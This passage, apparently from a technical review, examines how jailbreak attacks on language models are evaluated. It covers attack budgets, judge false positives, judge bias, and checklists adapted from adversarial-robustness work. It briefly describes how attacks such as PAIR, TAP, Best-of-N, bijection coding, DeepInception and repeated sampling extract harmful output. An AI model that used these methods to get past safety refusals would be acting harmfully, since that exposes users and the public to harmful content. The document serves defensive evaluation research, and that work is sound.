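| Second test | 16% (one search, up to 5 responses) | 66% (five responses) |

Rewriting led by 32 points in the first test and trailed by 50 in the second. With 50 requests, both gaps exceed three standard errors, so the choice of requests probably doesn't explain the reversal. However, Nguyen and colleagues ran each test only once and don't claim statistical significance.

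For rewriting, the second test cut both the number of responses and the number of separate searches, each starting from a different point. The published rates suggest that the cut in searches could account for most of the fall in the success rate. If one search succeeds on 16% of requests, five independent ones would succeed on about 58%, close to the 64% in the first test.

The second test isn't quite equal either, because rewriting also uses Vicuna to rephrase the request and to check whether its last answer was a refusal. Those calls don't count toward the five responses, though a company monitoring its service would see them.

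### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 1\%$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. PAIR's original maximum is also 90 attempts, but they are not independent because PAIR uses failed attempts to revise later ones.

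The formula applies to one request at a time, and applying it to an average over many requests gives too high an answer. Suppose half of the requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but after 90 attempts the attack has succeeded on about 42% of requests instead of 60%. In general, with $\bar p$ for the average,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^K.$$

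DeepInception, for example, succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request. If all the requests were equally hard, five responses per request would raise the rate to 85%, but the measured rate was 66%.

Two set-ups can therefore have the same success rate for single responses and very different rates for repeated ones. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled two Llama-2 models on 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for single responses stayed around 20%, except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and over 49 tries even a small chance per response makes at least one success likely.

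Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with no jailbreak. They sent each of their 50 requests to Llama-2 unchanged, 100 times, at their software's default temperature. With one response per request, none had succeeded under any of the three judges. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the strict judge. An informal manual reading gave about 42%.

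DeepInception, the best of the eight attacks on Llama-2, had reached 30% under the strict judge. Repeating the plain request 100 times therefore did better than any of them, though with a much larger budget. An attack that gets many attempts needs a baseline that repeats the plain request as many times.

### Which budget to match

Beyer and colleagues argue that a comparison should fix either the budget or the success rate. Otherwise, the result means little unless one attack is better on every measure. Xu and colleagues had already shown in *Bag of Tricks* (2024), which introduced the benchmark JailTrickBench, that an attack's ASR depends on its budget, the system prompt and the chat template.

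He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, fixed the budget. They gave 11 attacks up to 100 calls to the target per request and recorded the ASR after every call. The ranking changed along the way. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) is a relative of PAIR that explores several rewrites at once and drops the weak ones. Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters in a request and tries again. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 200 requests from HarmBench, the results were:

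| Calls to the target | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

TAP's early lead is more convincing than Best-of-N's later lead of 9 requests out of 200. Some of those 9 might be judging errors, since Best-of-N had up to 100 chances to get one. The crossover also depends on the model. On GPT-4o, TAP still led by 85.0% to 54.5% after 100 calls.

He and colleagues count calls because every black-box attack makes them and anyone can observe them, whereas the amount of computation inside a commercial model is usually secret. But attacks that make the same number of calls can use very different amounts of computation. ReNeLLM, one of the attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, needed only 3.9 calls to the target on average and reached 98.7%, the highest average ASR of the 11. It needed so few because it ran its own attacker model many times between calls.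 Best-of-N needs no attacker model.

Calls matter most to someone attacking a monitored service, and computation to someone who runs the target on their own hardware.

### Best, average and combined settings

Researchers who match budgets still have to choose an attack's other settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested nine configurations of PAIR on 100 requests. The configurations combined each of the three sets of attacker-model instructions that come with PAIR with an allowance of one, two or three attempts in a single conversation. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests, and the average across configurations was 39.7%. For 88% of requests, at least one of the nine succeeded.

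Maple and colleagues want papers to report all three numbers. The combined figure matters most to a defender, since pooling attacks tightens the bound on robustness. They conclude that the three sets of instructions complement each other, which may be true, but the extra attempts alone could explain the result. With three attempts each, the sets scored 53%, 55% and 69%. If their successes were independent, together they would reach about 93%, more than the 88% in the experiment. Running the best set three times would be a fairer comparison.

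The average is harder to interpret because it depends on which configurations the researchers include. In six of the nine configurations, PAIR had fewer than the three attempts per conversation that its inventors used.

The second attack in the study, bijection learning, teaches the model a substitution code by example and then asks the harmful question in code. Over 36 configurations on Mistral-7B, the best ASR was 81%, the average was 15.9% and the combined figure was 100%. One parameter is the number of letters the code leaves unchanged. In the best configuration it was 26, which by that definition means the code changed nothing and the request went out in plain English. The 30 configurations that did use a code averaged 6%. The gap between best and average therefore mostly reflects the difference between coded and plain requests.

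### How false positives accumulate

If every response to a request is a failure, and the judge wrongly accepts a failed response with probability $f$, the chance that the request counts as a success is

$$1-(1-f)^K.$$

This is the formula for real successes with $f$ in place of $p$, so an evaluator can't tell from the growth of the ASR with the number of attempts alone whether the successes are real or false. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate, which would produce false successes on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts.

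Real judges make more mistakes than that. Mu compared six common judges with human labels on two data sets, and the best of them wrongly accepted 3.9% of the failures in one and 5.8% in the other. The table applies those rates to PAIR's reduced budget of 9 responses, rewriting's 25 and PAIR's original 90:

| False-positive rate per response | 9 responses | 25 responses | 90 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
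| 1% | 9% | 22% | 60% |
| 3.9% | 30% | 63% | 97% |
| 5.8% | 42% | 78% | 99.5% |

These figures are probably too high because they assume that the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge rarely misclassifies a plain refusal, but it may misclassify the same kind of evasive answer every time, which would concentrate its mistakes on a few requests. The 3.9% also comes from a data set without outright refusals, so it would be lower for a model that mostly refuses.

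*A Coin Flip for Safety*, from a group that includes Leo Schwinn, who also re-tested circuit breakers, measured the problem directly. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already accepted as harmful. The responses came from plain requests and four attacks, including Best-of-N with up to 10,000 tries per request. According to the counts in the paper, people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but it also reports that responses became rarer as their harmfulness rose, which fits the counts.)

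Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. This sample was harder than ordinary use because one judge had already marked every response in it as a successful jailbreak, which left out the easy refusals. On a data set that includes refusals, the best judge in Mu's comparison agreed with people 92.3% of the time.

The paper proposes multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that are really harmful. With a precision of 50%, an ASR of 80% would become 40%. This can correct too much when a request has several accepted responses, because the attack succeeds if any one of them is really harmful.

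### Judges that favor a model or an attack

Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, on 5,269,564 responses. The gap between the judges varied by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models, even though the four models in one comparison all derived from Mistral-7B. A researcher who used only one judge would have favored some models over others, though the comparison doesn't show which judge was wrong. Beyer and colleagues recommend using several judges and checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defense.

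Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found a case in which switching from one judge to another changes which model appears weaker. They ran GCG on two models with 520 requests each and scored the same responses with eight judges. One of the researchers also labeled all 1,040 responses by hand.

| Judge | ASR on Llama-2-7B | ASR on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
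| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama-3, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation, a general filter for harmful text, wrongly flagged 34 Llama-3 responses, most of which were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

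The reversal depends on a few dozen responses and one person's labels, and the HarmBench difference is not significant after correction for multiple tests. The other six judges scored the two models within a point of each other. All eight scored a second attack, which disables refusal inside the model, far above GCG, but the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points.

Wan and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to how papers define harmful output. Of 76 papers they reviewed, 23 gave no definition and only 5 wrote their own. Most of the rest took one from earlier work or left it to the judge.

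Requiring more harmful verdicts before counting an attack as successful doesn't always change how attacks rank. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), Monteuuis and colleagues found that PAIR stayed ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N, when they required ten harmful verdicts instead of one. They conclude that rankings don't depend on how many verdicts an evaluator requires. Ten requests are too few to establish that, and running the same judge ten times can't correct a bias that affects every verdict.

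### Two conditions for a valid comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together enough to make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. In their medical example, one treatment's survival rate covers two years and another's covers three, so the higher rate doesn't identify the better treatment. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures the quantity it stands for.

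A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still distort the comparison between them. Suppose the true success rate is 50% on both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model, it marks 76% of successes and 16% of failures as successes, so the expected ASR is 46%. On the second, it marks 90% of successes and 30% of failures as successes, so the expected ASR is 60%, which is 14 points higher even though the models are equally vulnerable.

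The first test of rewriting and DeepInception fails the coherence condition because its two success rates measure different things. DeepInception's 32% is the chance that one response succeeds, while rewriting's 64% is the chance of success after five searches and up to 25 responses. The second test comes closer to meeting the condition because it allows each attack at most five responses. Whether that is close enough depends on the threat model. If the attacker can make only a limited number of calls to Vicuna, rewriting's extra calls should count too, and rewriting would probably fall further behind.

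Neither test establishes validity. DeepInception produces layered stories, and on Vicuna the classifier accepted none of them while the strict judge accepted 32%. If the strict judge accepts fiction too readily, part of DeepInception's 50-point lead comes from judging error. Human labels for a sample of both attacks' responses would show how large that part is.

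## What the cases share, and which checks would have caught them

A change of budget caused the reversal between rewriting and DeepInception, but most of the other distorted results had different causes. The table lists fourteen cases. "Stronger" means the fault made a defense or model look more robust than it was.

| Case | Cause | Target looked | Size | Check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
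| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Attack not fitted to the defense | Stronger | Robust accuracy 80%, then 30% | Compare with a transferred attack |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Implementation error in the copy of the defense | Weaker | 0% on the copy, against the claimed accuracy on the real defense | Reproduce clean accuracy at the recommended settings |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps, too small | Stronger | 48%, then 0% | Double the number of steps |
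| Sabre, first release | Implementation error | Stronger | Fell to 0% | Raise the limit until accuracy must reach chance |
| PGD in four libraries | Implementation error | Stronger | 67%, then 44% on one defense | Save the best point found |
| FGSM in DEEPSEC | Probably an implementation error | Stronger | ASR 30.4%, then 66% | Run another library's version on the same model |
| GCG with a misplaced space | Implementation error | Stronger | ASR up to 28% lower | Compare the target phrase with the model's own tokens |
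| GCG suffixes that nobody can type | Implementation error | Weaker | Unknown | Rerun the attack from plain text |
| GCG with and without a system prompt | Changed setting | Either | ASR 47% to 85% | Publish the full input |
| GTA rebuilt from its paper | Missing settings | Stronger | ASR at most 51.4%, then 100% | Audit against the official code |
| Embedding attack on circuit breakers | Poor settings, then different counting | Stronger | ASR 15.7%, then 57.2%, then 100% | Require near-total success without the defense |
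| Fixed prompts on GPT-5 Mini | Attack not fitted to the target | Stronger | ASR 0%, then 75% | Test the attack without any defense |
| Rewriting against DeepInception | Changed budget | Ranking reversed | Lead of 32 points, then deficit of 50 | Plot success against budget |
| Translation attack | Different counting | Weaker | ASR 96%, then 2.7% | Read a sample of responses |

Nine of the fourteen faults made the target look too strong. The real imbalance may be smaller, because most people who re-tested these results were trying to break defenses and would seldom have noticed one that was stronger than reported. Almost none of the checks in the last column require a new attack.

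Errors are easier to detect in tests of image classifiers, where a working attack with no limit on pixel changes must succeed and the classifier's answer is either right or wrong. According to *AdversariaLLM*, language models have no natural equivalent of this limit, because realistic attackers can send almost any text. Evaluators have to equalize queries, time or computation instead. A working attack with no limits can also fail if training has removed the model's ability to write harmful text. Judging the replies introduces further errors.

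Jailbreak tests are also harder to repeat. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on common image datasets to converge within about 1,000 steps, so running one for twice as long takes little compute. Doubling GCG's 256,000 evaluations per request takes much more. With hosted models, researchers can't see the gradients or the exact token sequence, and the model may change before anyone repeats the test.

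### Six indicators of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues turned the commonest failures of gradient attacks on classifiers into six automatic indicators, each with a suggested repair.

| Indicator | When it fires | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | Substitute a gradient with BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image move the loss by 10% or more on average | Average gradients over many draws |
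| Silent success | The last image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss is still falling when the attack stops | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the real defense | Attack the whole defense |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on its changes | Change the loss |

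For unstable predictions, the evaluator draws 100 points very close to the image and compares their losses $L_i$ with the loss $L_0$ at the image itself:

$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

For incomplete optimization, let $\hat{L}^{(t)}$ be the lowest loss the attack has reached by step $t$. (The attack here minimizes its loss.) The indicator measures how much of the total improvement came in the last ten of $n$ steps:

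$$D = \frac{\left|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-10)}\right|}{\max_t \hat{L}^{(t)} - \min_t \hat{L}^{(t)}}.$$

The check flags an attack when $D$ reaches 1%. If the loss falls from 10 to 2 over 50 steps and is 2.4 after step 40, then $D$ is 0.4/8, or 5%, and the attack stopped too early.

The checks are ordered to save computation. The evaluator first tests the gradients and their stability on ten images, because a failure there would waste a full run of the attack. After the full run, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure. If none of these explains why the attack is failing, the evaluator removes the limit and tries again on ten images.

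Pintor and colleagues applied this routine to several defenses whose evaluations had known faults. Defensive distillation trains a network whose outputs saturate, which makes its gradients numerically useless. The gradient indicator fired, and an attack on the raw scores lowered robust accuracy from 95% to 1%. In another case, the original researchers had crafted attack images against a model without its JPEG compression step, then tested them on the complete defense. The transfer failure indicator fired on 78% of the images, and the repaired attack lowered accuracy from 74% to 1%.

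No indicator fired on an undefended classifier or on an adversarially trained one, whose evaluations were sound. But two models are a small test for false alarms, and the results on newer defenses are harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of APGD on six recent, supposedly robust classifiers. The unconstrained failure indicator fired for all six, on two to ten of the ten images tested, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. The indicator does show that the search got stuck, but they did not build better attacks on these models, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the published accuracies would fall.

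Two of the indicators apply easily to GCG. The silent success indicator would catch a working suffix that the code discards, and the incomplete optimization indicator would catch a run that ends too soon. PAIR has no gradients to inspect, so it needs other checks.

### An attack that has to succeed

An attack's failure would mean more if the evaluator knew that a solution existed. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed building a classifier with a planted solution and running the attack on that. For each test image, the procedure is:

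1. Make 999 slightly altered copies of the image within the permitted range, and one copy at a corner of the range, where every pixel value has moved by the full limit $\varepsilon$.
2. Run them all through the defended network without its last layer, and keep the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original and the 999 copies in class 0 and the corner copy in class 1. Skip the image if no such layer separates them perfectly.
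4. Run the defense's original attack on this new two-class classifier.

With $f^*$ for the network without its last layer, $g$ for the new layer, $x$ for the image and $x_b$ for the corner copy, the new classifier $h$ satisfies

$$h = g \circ f^*, \qquad h(x) = 0, \qquad h(x_b) = 1, \qquad \lVert x_b - x \rVert_\infty = \varepsilon.$$

The attack passes on this image if it finds any point within the limit that $h$ puts in class 1, whether or not it is the planted one. Because $f^*$ stays the same, anything in it that masks gradients remains. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original's, since very large or small scores can defeat a weak attack. To pass overall, an attack must succeed on at least 95% of images.

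The test must also be hard enough. If a random search with a comparable number of tries does nearly as well as the attack, passing means little. The evaluator can make the test harder by moving the boundary between the classes closer to the planted point, which leaves a smaller target. This worked well on a defense by Mustafa and colleagues. The original PGD attack had left it with 32.32% robust accuracy, APGD with 8.16%, and a third attack, FAB, with 0.71%. As the test became harder, PGD and APGD found fewer of the planted solutions, while FAB still found one every time.

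Zimmermann and colleagues tried the test on thirteen published defenses, and the original attacks failed it for eleven. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven. The other two are more interesting evidence because the attacks failed the test before anyone knew of a break.

Sarkar and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 60.15% for their training method. In a test with planted solutions, the attack used to evaluate it found the solution only 4% of the time. The attack failed because the code had not frozen the statistics used in batch normalization, a type of layer that rescales its inputs using their average and spread, so the model changed while the attack was running. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then passed the test on every image, and the defense's accuracy fell to 1% or less. They don't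 report results for each change alone, so the extra steps may account for some of the fall.

The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues, with a reported accuracy of 99%. Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted image must get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, because a detector built for ordinary images may reject few images in the artificial task. The inverted version therefore plants an image that the detector rejects, and the attack must find one like it. Yang and colleagues' attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions because it targeted only the classifier. A new attack that also imitated the features of a normal image scored 99% and brought the defense's accuracy below 12%.

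Two faulty evaluations passed the planted test. In one, by Sen and colleagues, the attack code was correct, but the evaluation set it to move images away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label. If the classifier was already wrong about an image, the attack could correct the mistake. The planted test can't catch this because its classifier starts out right on every image, so the two labels are always the same. In the other, on a defense by Zhang and Wang, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

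The test caught eleven of the thirteen bad evaluations, but the experiment included no good ones, so it can't show how often the test would reject a good evaluation. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had substantially lowered the defenses' accuracy. A failed test is a reason to distrust a low attack success rate, but not a high one.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues had already collected many simpler checks in their 2019 guide. Several of them rest on one inequality. If everything in a set of attacks $A$ is also open to a better-equipped attacker with the set $B$, then

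$$\max_{a \in A} \alpha(a, D) \;\le\; \max_{b \in B} \alpha(b, D).$$

An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, a larger limit on pixel changes should never lower the success rate, and an attacker with the model's weights should do at least as well as one who can only send queries. Gradient attacks should also beat random noise, which the guide suggests trying on about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand samples each. If a result breaks this order, the fault is in the search used by the attack that should have done better. Results in the expected order prove much less, because both attacks may be weak.

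Other items test the attack on a simplified version of the defense. If a defense is randomized, the evaluator can fix the random choice and attack that single version. If the attack still fails, it probably has a bug. If it succeeds, the evaluator gradually restores the randomness and tracks how the success rate falls. The evaluator can also remove the defense's protective parts and attack what remains, which should be easy to break.

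Carlini and colleagues recommend a positive control for any new attack, which means checking that it can break a model known to be insecure or deliberately made insecure. The same advice applies to re-implemented attacks, because their code is new. This check would have caught several of the cases in the table, including the fixed prompts that never worked on GPT-5 Mini.

No single check is enough. The guide advises doubling the number of attack steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise, which would have exposed the flaw in the ensemble-diversity evaluation. The last version of Sabre would have passed that check despite its reversed attack, but removing the limit on pixel changes would have exposed the error immediately.

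Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and ask researchers not to follow it mechanically. They expect some useless defenses to satisfy every item, and note that the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses, does not. Pintor and colleagues add that researchers mostly neglected the guide because applying it takes skill and no tool automated it.

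### A standard for language models

No published checklist covers all the faults in the jailbreak cases, but one can be put together from existing advice. In the table, "published" marks steps that the named researchers recommend for language models, and "inferred" marks steps that follow from practice with image classifiers or from the cases above.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Reproduce a known result on a reference model | Inferred from the positive control of Carlini and colleagues |
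| Confirm that an unconstrained attack succeeds | Inferred from the same guide |
| Inspect token alignment | Published by Beyer and colleagues |
| Rerun the attack from plain text | Inferred from advice by Beyer and colleagues to store attacks as text |
| Audit the code against the official version | Inferred from the rebuilt attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* |
| Tune every baseline equally | Inferred from the comparisons with changed budgets |
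| Report success against budget | Published by Beyer and colleagues |
| Give confidence intervals | Published by Beyer and colleagues |
| Check about 100 judgments by hand | Published by Beyer and colleagues |
| Release configurations and outputs | Published by Chao and colleagues and in *AdversariaLLM* |

The reference model should use the same tokenizer and chat template as the target where possible, because a GCG implementation can work on Vicuna and still have a fault that affects only Llama-2. A gap between the re-implementation's score and the published one can also be due to chance. If a paper reports 56% success on 100 requests and the re-implementation scores 45% on another 100, the 11-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors.

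For a model with open weights, the embedding attack can serve as the unconstrained attack. It should succeed on nearly every request without the defense. If it does, but fails with the defense, the evaluator still has to find out whether the defense removed the harmful ability or blocked the attack's search.

To check token alignment, the evaluator lets the model answer a few requests normally and saves the token IDs of its replies. The attack code's target phrase should begin with the same whitespace and control tokens, in the same positions. The two must be compared by token ID, not as readable text.

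After the attack finishes, the evaluator saves the final prompt as plain text, sends it through the normal chat interface to a freshly loaded model, and judges the new reply. Only successes in this retest count. The drop from the original ASR shows how much the attack relied on token sequences that nobody could type, or on small differences in how the software ran.

An audit against the official code is most useful for default settings, prompt formats and retry rules, which the papers on the rebuilt attacks left out. If no official code exists, the authors may be able to answer questions.

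**Tuning and budget.** Each attack, old or new, should be tuned with the same number of trial configurations, on development requests that are excluded from the final test. The final result should be a curve of ASR against the number of queries or the amount of computation used. The AdversariaLLM toolkit measures the computation used to find a prompt separately from the computation used to sample replies to it. This matters because GCG uses almost all of its computation on the search, while Best-of-N uses almost all of it on replies.

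**Intervals.** With 75 successes on 150 requests, the estimated rate is 50% and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{150}} \approx 4.1\%.$$

An interval of 1.96 standard errors either way runs from 42% to 58%. The exact method that Beyer and colleagues use gives nearly the same range, 41.7% to 58.3%. Halving the width would take 600 requests. For two attacks tested on separate sets of 150 requests, a gap near the middle of the scale has to exceed about 11 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. If both attacks use the same requests, comparing them request by request is usually more precise. These intervals don't include judging errors or random variation between attack runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

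**Judgments.** A sample of 100 is most informative if half comes from responses the judge accepted and half from those it rejected. Suppose the measured ASR is 40% with one response per request, and a human reader agrees with 45 of 50 acceptances but finds 2 real successes among 50 rejections. The corrected rate is

$$0.40 \times 0.90 + 0.60 \times 0.04 = 38.4\%.$$

A sample of 100 judgments will reveal only large errors. If a reader finds 10 mistakes in it, the true error rate could be from about 5% to 18%. Each attack and defense needs its own sample.

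Small settings need recording too. On Llama-3.1-8B, Beyer and colleagues raised GCG's ASR from 77% to 85% by switching from Meta's chat template to Hugging Face's, and lowered it to 71% by storing the weights in 8 bits. Other researchers can trace such differences only if the configuration and outputs, including the failures, are released.

### What two benchmarks require

JailbreakBench standardizes most of what happens after an attack produces its prompts. Submitters provide the attack's prompts, threat model and settings. The benchmark supplies fixed system prompts and templates, generates 150 tokens per reply without random sampling, and uses Llama-3-70B as the judge. Chao and colleagues do not let submitters use that judge in their attacks, and may inspect successes by hand. They also flag any defense that makes a model refuse more than 90% of a set of harmless requests.

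The benchmark does not standardize the attack code or restrict its settings. Chao and colleagues chose this because an adaptive attack may have to change for each defense, but it also allows a faulty baseline to meet all the rules. In their own tests, GCG succeeded on 3 of 100 requests to Llama-2. The published prompts let anyone judge those replies again, but a failed prompt from broken code looks much like a failed prompt from working code. The results also lack confidence intervals. The 95% interval for 3 successes in 100 runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, and even a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%.

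JailbreakBench's results for defenses need more caution. GCG's prompts succeeded on 80% of requests to Vicuna, but on only 4% after Chao and colleagues added SmoothLLM, a defense that tests several randomly altered copies of a prompt. They acknowledge that they did not adapt the prompts to SmoothLLM, and call this possibly the simplest type of evaluation.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, released a first version of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025 and a fuller one in 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

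The preparation follows several steps of the standard. The team tried different configurations of each attack on about 15 development requests, which it kept out of the final test, and chose the most successful configuration. It also labeled 859 responses by hand. The team did not fully separate development models from test models, since it had used one of the eight models to help generate prompts for an attack and choose configurations. The report discloses this and warns that the attacks may look too strong against that model.

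Maple and colleagues could not reproduce the published success rates of some attacks. They suggest that the original papers used looser definitions of success or older, weaker models. Both explanations are reasonable, but an outside reader can't rule out implementation errors, because the report doesn't name the attacks or say how far the rates differed, and only authorized reviewers can see the code. Access is restricted because published prompts could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass the test. At least one member organization has reviewed the code.

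The judge is a bigger problem. On the hand-labeled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those rates held in the benchmark, a completely safe model would score 37.9% unsafe, about twice the average the benchmark measured under attack. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark, perhaps because more of them were plain refusals. This makes the headline figures more trustworthy, but it also means that the measured error rates can't be used to correct them. Nine people labeled an initial 40 of the responses and mostly agreed on the verdict, but one person labeled the rest. The hand-labeled set also contains no examples of two attacks that the team added later.

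Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. A real attacker could simply send the plain request, so the best attack can't be worse than no attack. The benchmark allows this result because it averages over its jailbreaks instead of taking the best one for each request. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons for the drop, including models that could not decode the rewritten request and models that recognized the jailbreak. Whatever the reason, the drop doesn't show that these models are robust.

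The benchmark covers only single messages and existing attacks, and its attackers don't adapt to the model under test. Maple and colleagues are withholding detailed results for each model until they can give margins of error that include the judge's mistakes.

### Cost, sample size and proof

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreak attacks already take a lot of compute, and that the larger tests they recommend could exclude university researchers with few GPUs. This is a fair objection to running every attack on thousands of requests, but most of the checks are much smaller. Inspecting token alignment takes a handful of replies, and a reader can check 100 judgments in a day or so. Even the planted-solution experiments took only about 2,500 GPU-hours on ordinary graphics cards for thirteen defenses, or roughly 190 each.

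Skipping the checks also leaves more work for others. Carlini and colleagues report that the team behind the 2018 attacks on masked gradients spent five times longer re-implementing defenses than evaluating them. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new collections of test requests with a small development set for quick experiments and a full set for a paper's main claims. They admit that researchers might start treating the small set as sufficient.

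A small sample can be enough to show that a defense is weak. If an attack succeeds on 50 of 50 requests, its true success rate is very probably above 92%. Comparing two similar attacks takes more requests. An evaluator needs nearly 400 for each attack to reliably distinguish a true rate of 50% from one of 60%. Beyer and colleagues calculate that some key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive on public test sets alone.

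Passing every check doesn't prove a defense robust. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which find known kinds of bugs but can't show that none remain. Mathematical proofs of robustness exist for some image classifiers, but Carlini and colleagues note that these proofs cover only the particular images tested and usually guarantee much less robustness than the best unproven defenses appear to have.

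The checks still change how much a failed attack should count. Let $s$ be the share of new defenses that are really robust, and $d$ the chance that an attack breaks a weak one. If the attack never breaks a robust defense, the chance that a defense is robust after the attack fails is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)(1-d)}.$$

Suppose one new defense in ten is robust. If a faulty attack breaks only 30% of weak defenses, a defense that survives it has about a 14% chance of being robust. If a well-checked attack breaks 90% of weak defenses, that chance rises to 53%, so nearly half of the survivors are still weak.
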